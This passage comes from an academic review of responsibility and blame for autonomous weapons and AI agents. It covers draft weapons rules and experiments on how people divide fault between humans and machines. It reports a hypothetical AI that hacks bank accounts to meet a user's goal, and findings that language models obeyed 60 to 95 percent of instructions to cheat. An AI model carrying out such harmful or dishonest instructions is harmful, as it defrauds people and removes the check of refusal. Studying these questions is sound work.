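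The group already has a draft of the instrument, though its final contents are not yet known. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which reflects the provisional consensus of December 2025, covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks. Under the draft, people and states remain responsible for their decisions about such weapons "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

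The inference marked by "since" is too strong. Sparrow agrees that a machine cannot be responsible, and uses this as one of his premises for concluding that *no one* is. To show that a human is responsible, one has to point to something she did wrong, and ruling out the machine doesn't do this. The sentence is sensible as policy because it denies officers the excuse that Air Canada tried, but it doesn't answer Sparrow, because it assumes what he disputes.

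Other parts of the draft answer him better because they give people duties they can break. Under the draft, states should make sure that those who use a weapon can anticipate and control its effects, by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission through learning in the field, which would exclude much of what Matthias feared. They should train crews, try to reduce automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), and investigate incidents. The Patriot crews of 2003 would have benefited from most of this. An officer who sent out a weapon whose effects she could not anticipate would be at fault for that decision, even if she could not have known whom it would kill. However, many of these duties are worded only as things states "should" do, and none becomes a new binding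 rule until states adopt the text in a binding form.

The Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two more rules. One would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be a lawful target then, but it may be carrying schoolchildren when the weapon strikes. An earlier version of the draft contained this limit, but the July 2026 version did not.

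The other proposal is to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Sparrow's example was an aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He found it hard to hold the officer who launched it responsible because she had not chosen that attack. Under a ban, no one would need to show that she had. She would be at fault for launching a forbidden weapon at people, and the soldiers' deaths would be the kind of harm the ban was meant to prevent.

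## How people assign blame in experiments

The jurors in *Benavides* had to divide the fault for a death between a distracted driver and the company that made his car. Psychologists have put similar questions to thousands of people, usually by describing an invented accident and asking how much each party is to blame. These experiments can show whether people look for a culprit and where they place the blame, but not who deserves it. Some also test whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them.

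### When the driver and the car both err

Awad et al. (2020) asked Americans about a car that kills a pedestrian while two drivers share control of it. The primary driver steers, and the secondary driver watches and is supposed to step in if the primary driver makes a mistake. Each driver can be a human or a machine. With Tesla's Autopilot, for example, the machine drives and the human supervises, while Toyota's Guardian system supervises a human driver.

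In one version of the accident, the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly swerves into the pedestrian. In the other, the primary driver heads for the pedestrian and the secondary driver fails to step in, so both have erred. The first experiment had 786 participants, each of whom read about one type of car and both accidents. They rated each driver's blameworthiness and causal responsibility for the death on 100-point scales. The two ratings hardly differed, so the researchers combined them.

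When only the secondary driver erred, people blamed it about equally whether it was a human (87 points) or a machine (84). When both drivers erred, people blamed the human more. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the article, give the average ratings for that accident:

| Who drives and who supervises | Primary driver's rating | Secondary driver's rating |
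|---|---|---|
| Human drives, machine supervises | 78 | 53 |
| Machine drives, human supervises | 57 | 73 |
| Human drives, human supervises | 74 | 74 |
| Machine drives, machine supervises | 68 | 69 |

Participants gave a machine 68 or 69 points of blame when it failed alongside another machine, but only 53 or 57 when it failed in the same way alongside a human. This is not quite a moral crumple zone, because the human got about the same amount of blame with either partner. Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so they were not simply expecting less of the machine.

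The size of the effect varied a lot. The human's rating exceeded the machine's by about 17 points in the first two experiments. In a third, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, the difference was less than 4 points. The 2018 version analysed the data differently and reported no significant difference for that experiment. The difference was about 11 points when 375 people read about the crash in a realistic newspaper article, but it fell to 2.6 points when the polling firm YouGov repeated that experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Both groups read articles, so the format cannot explain the drop. The participants in the first three experiments came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and they may not have been typical of the public.

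Awad and Levine worry that juries will let carmakers off too lightly when a human has also erred, so that the makers have too little reason to improve their cars. They recommend safety rules set by the government instead. How serious the problem is depends on which experiment one believes. Suppose jurors turned their ratings directly into shares of a $10 million loss. In the first experiment, the machine's ratings in the two cars with a human and a machine average about 55 and the human's about 75, so the carmaker's share would be

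55 / (55 + 75) ≈ 42 percent,

or $4.2 million. The ratings in the national sample were about 67 and 69, which would make the carmaker's share 49 percent, or $4.9 million. An equal split would be $5 million, so the bias costs the carmaker's victims $800,000 by the first estimate and only $100,000 by the second. Real jurors also hear evidence for days and discuss it with one another. Those in *Benavides* blamed the driver more, but the punitive damages they awarded against Tesla hardly suggest that they overlooked the company.

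Other research on crashes has produced mixed results. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes one study in which people held an autonomous car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious crash, and another in which they judged the automated crash more harshly and blamed its designers more. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites Li and others, who found that people held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous car caused a crash than when a human driver did. It also cites Zhai and others, who found that people held humans less responsible as cars became more automated, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, participants worked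 with a human, a robot or a computer, and how responsible they held their partner did not differ significantly between the three.

### The wish to punish machines

People who blame a car may be speaking loosely. As Awad and Levine point out, people say a forest fire is to blame for driving residents from their homes without thinking anyone should punish the fire. Lima, Cha and colleagues therefore asked about punishment directly in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020). They showed 3,315 Americans a short story about an offence in medicine or war. The offender was an AI program, a robot or a human, and acted either under supervision or independently.

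Participants gave the machines an average of 1.48 for responsibility and 1.42 for how much punishment they deserved, on a four-point scale that appears to run from 0 to 3. Humans averaged 2.34 and 2.41. Participants rated the machines' awareness of what they had done at only 0.54, compared with 1.92 for humans, but most still wanted to punish the machines to some extent.

They also doubted that punishment would work. On a scale with zero as its midpoint, they tended to deny that it would give a machine what it deserved (−0.89) or deter it from further offences (−0.75). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), without which a machine could not pay a fine. Reform was the only purpose they thought punishment might serve (0.55). Some may therefore have understood "punishing" an AI program as correcting it, which would make their answers less contradictory than they look. But if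 reform were their reason, those who expected it to work should have wanted more punishment than those who didn't, and they did not.

Participants blamed the machine, but they also held the manufacturer and the other people and organisations around it responsible. They held the supervisor less responsible, and everyone else more responsible, when the machine acted on its own than when it was supervised. Some of the blame thus seems to move from the supervisor to the makers as a machine gains autonomy, which is appropriate if supervisors have less control.

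A review by Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), *Till I can get my satisfaction*, found very little research on the wish to punish AI. It describes an older experiment in which a computer program cheated people out of a fair share of some money. They gave up part of their own reward to reduce the program's, although they later acknowledged that money meant nothing to it. What angry people do may therefore differ from what they endorse in a survey. Ungless and colleagues suspect that punishing a developer in the machine's place may leave victims unsatisfied, but nobody has established this, and they call for experiments.

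How human a machine seems may also matter. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found in three studies that people blame an AI system more when they see it as having a mind, and warned that companies could use this to make AI a scapegoat. But a machine does not need to seem human to attract blame. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people assigned part of the responsibility for a car accident to an AI warning system, even though it only advised the driver, but not to a purely mechanical one.

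### Sparrow's bomber in three countries

The most direct test of Danaher's retribution gap uses Sparrow's example of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and retributive dispositions*, put the case to 307 participants (after exclusions) in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their version, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. About half the participants read that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and the rest read that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". All participants then rated the responsibility of the pilot and the general on seven-point scales.

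Americans and Germans on average rated the AI pilot's moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale, and the Japanese average was not significantly different from the midpoint. These ratings contradict Sparrow's expectation that people would resist holding a machine morally responsible. Participants in all three countries still rated the AI pilot as less responsible than the human pilot on average, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany.

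Participants held the general more responsible when he had sent an AI pilot rather than a human one, by about 0.65 standard deviations overall. This roughly offset the lower responsibility they assigned to the AI pilot, so the average for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the human and AI versions. Kneer and Christen conclude that people want to hold someone responsible just as much when a machine does the killing, and that they partly excuse the humans involved. The second conclusion is true only in the sense that participants held the general who sent an AI pilot less responsible than a human pilot, though they held him more responsible than a general who sent a human pilot.

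Participants in the three countries gave similar answers, but all three are rich, industrialised democracies, and Kneer and Christen warn that people elsewhere may judge differently. The participants also had only two candidates to choose from. If the list had included the programmers or the manufacturer, participants might have assigned them some of the machine's responsibility.

Experiments on people who supervise or operate weapons are still scarce. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which covers military teams of humans and AI, calls for more research on how much responsibility operators feel and how outsiders judge them. The paper on low-rank agents describes one relevant experiment, about a drone strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. People held a human pilot much more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents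 about equally for either choice.

*Don't blame me* (2026) tested how the number of options open to a human overseer affects judgements of responsibility. Participants had one, two, four or six actions to choose from. The number had a large effect on how responsible they thought the overseer was, but no significant effect on how responsible they thought the developer was. People do not automatically shift responsibility to the developer when their view of the overseer changes.

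### When the machine cannot be at fault

When people use AI agents, blame can also fall on the user, who gives an instruction and may not know how the agent will carry it out. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) described a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking into bank accounts. The case resembles Krook's imagined agent that turns a lawful goal into a crime. The 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 on average and the user's at 45. Awad and Levine found the reverse, but the human driver in their case had failed to avoid a pedestrian, whereas this user had made no obvious mistake. Participants in this experiment also had no developer to blame.

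Courts cannot assign fault to an AI system, so jurors who blame one must assign that fault to another party. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how people reassign it. Each of 199 Americans read two of four stories, including one in which criminals use a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping and one in which an AI system deletes important business data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it, then divided it again after being told that an AI system cannot legally be at fault.

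In the first round, 36 percent of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. Three of them gave identical answers about a leaked manuscript, but then reassigned the AI's 15 percent in different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
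| Third participant, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second raised everyone else's share proportionally. The third lowered the company's share and greatly raised the victim's. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law reduced her compensation by her share of the fault, she could recover $90,000 under the first answer but only $75,000 under the third.

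In 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI, the company did not take on the AI's whole share of the blame. This figure includes people who, like the second participant, merely kept the other shares in proportion. Only 27 percent of the answers (26 of 95) gave the company less than its proportional share, which is the stricter test. Some of these changes may also have been reasonable. Nguyen and colleagues wrote two of the stories so that the company did not help cause the harm, so a participant could have good reason to blame the user instead.

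Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and thinking that everyday AI systems can plan or feel. This fits poorly with Joo's results. However, Joo also manipulated how much of a mind the AI seemed to have, while Nguyen and colleagues only asked participants about AI minds at the end.

### Cheating through a machine

The experiments described above asked people to judge someone else, but in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave participants a chance to cheat. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six always paid the most. The real rolls added up to 35, so someone who reported ten sixes, for a total of 60, gained an extra 25 cents.

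In the first experiment, with 597 Americans, some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others instructed a simple program to do it, through one of three interfaces:

- With *rules*, they told the program which number to report for each possible roll. To cheat, they had to write the lie down, for example "if the roll is 2, report 6".
- With *training data*, they chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from. One was honest, one exaggerated some of the rolls and one reported only sixes.
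- With a *goal*, they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The program worked out which numbers to report.

About 95 percent of people were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to an AI system, the share fell to about 75 percent if they gave it rules, 50 percent if they chose its training data and 15 percent if they set it a goal. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

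The figure of 15 percent is close to what random choice would produce, since only one of the seven positions on the dial counted as honest and someone who set it at random would have been honest about 14 percent of the time. With training data, a random choice would have been honest a third of the time. The interfaces therefore differed in how easily someone could be counted as a cheat, as well as in how vague the instructions were. However, the main results held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

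The researchers suggest that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a vague goal lets them cheat without spelling out the lie. This is plausible, but participants' answers about their feelings showed no clear pattern, so the experiments are stronger evidence of the behaviour than of the motive. Whether the goal is vague also seems to matter more than whether a machine carries it out. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for cheating, and such requests were not significantly more common for machines than for humans. In a version about tax, participants intended machines to declare a slightly smaller share of income than humans, 82.9 percent compared with 85.0 percent.

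Human and machine agents differed much more in their responses. Humans obeyed only about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat fully, even though obeying paid better. The language models, all of them now old, obeyed about 60 to 95 percent. Replacing human subordinates with machines therefore removes the safeguard of human refusal, unless the developer has built in another.

A person who turns the dial to "maximize profit" has a poor excuse if she later says she never told the program to lie. The false reports can be traced to her choice, because she controlled the setting and could easily have foreseen the result. Much the same is true of a manager who tells an AI agent to cut costs and asks no questions about its methods. Vague goals may thus produce many cases that only look like responsibility gaps.

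It is less clear whether outsiders accept the excuse. In a laboratory experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), published as *Hiding Behind Machines*, decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people. This conflicts with Kneer and Christen's result, in which participants gave a higher rating to the general who sent an AI pilot. One difference is that Feier and colleagues studied punishment, while Kneer and Christen asked for ratings of responsibility. The decision to use a weapon may also seem much more serious when the weapon can choose to bomb people.

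Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that it helped in a game where everyone may lose money unless the group contributes enough to a common fund. But the paper also cites a survey of more than 90 experiments, which found that people tend to be more selfish when computer players are present. The effect of delegation probably depends largely on whether a person must commit in advance to a fair rule or can leave the details to the machine.

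### Do people want a culprit and find none?

Danaher predicted that people would look for someone to punish and often find no fitting target. The experiments support the first half of his prediction fairly well. People wanted to hold someone responsible for the AI pilot's war crime about as much as for the human pilot's, and many wanted to punish machines they thought were barely aware of anything. But they usually found a target, blaming the machine, the people around it, or both. If there is a retribution gap, it is between the targets people choose and those that deserve punishment.

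The methods also make it easy to blame someone. Participants who have to rate a robot's responsibility from one to seven may pick a number even if they had not thought of blaming it before. Nguyen and colleagues required the shares to add up to 100 percent, so their participants could not answer that no one was at fault. Most of the studies used written stories of a few sentences, which leave out the grief, news reports and months of investigation that follow a real death.

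Kneer and Christen's case comes closest to a possible responsibility gap, since General Smith ordered an attack on a factory, not on the soldiers. Participants may have blamed him because they needed a scapegoat, or because they reasoned, as defenders of tracing do, that he should not have sent a machine that could make such a decision. The ratings are consistent with either explanation.

A better test would compare three versions of the pump accident. In the first, an engineer skips an important safety test. In the second, everyone takes proper care and the software still gives the wrong dose. In the third, a hidden flaw cracks a valve in an ordinary pump. Participants could answer that no one was to blame. If they gave that answer for the valve but still looked for a culprit when the software failed, they would be responding to the machine's autonomy and not just to the injury. The researchers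 could then tell some participants that the hospital had explained the accident, apologised and paid for the patient's care, and see whether they still wanted to punish someone.
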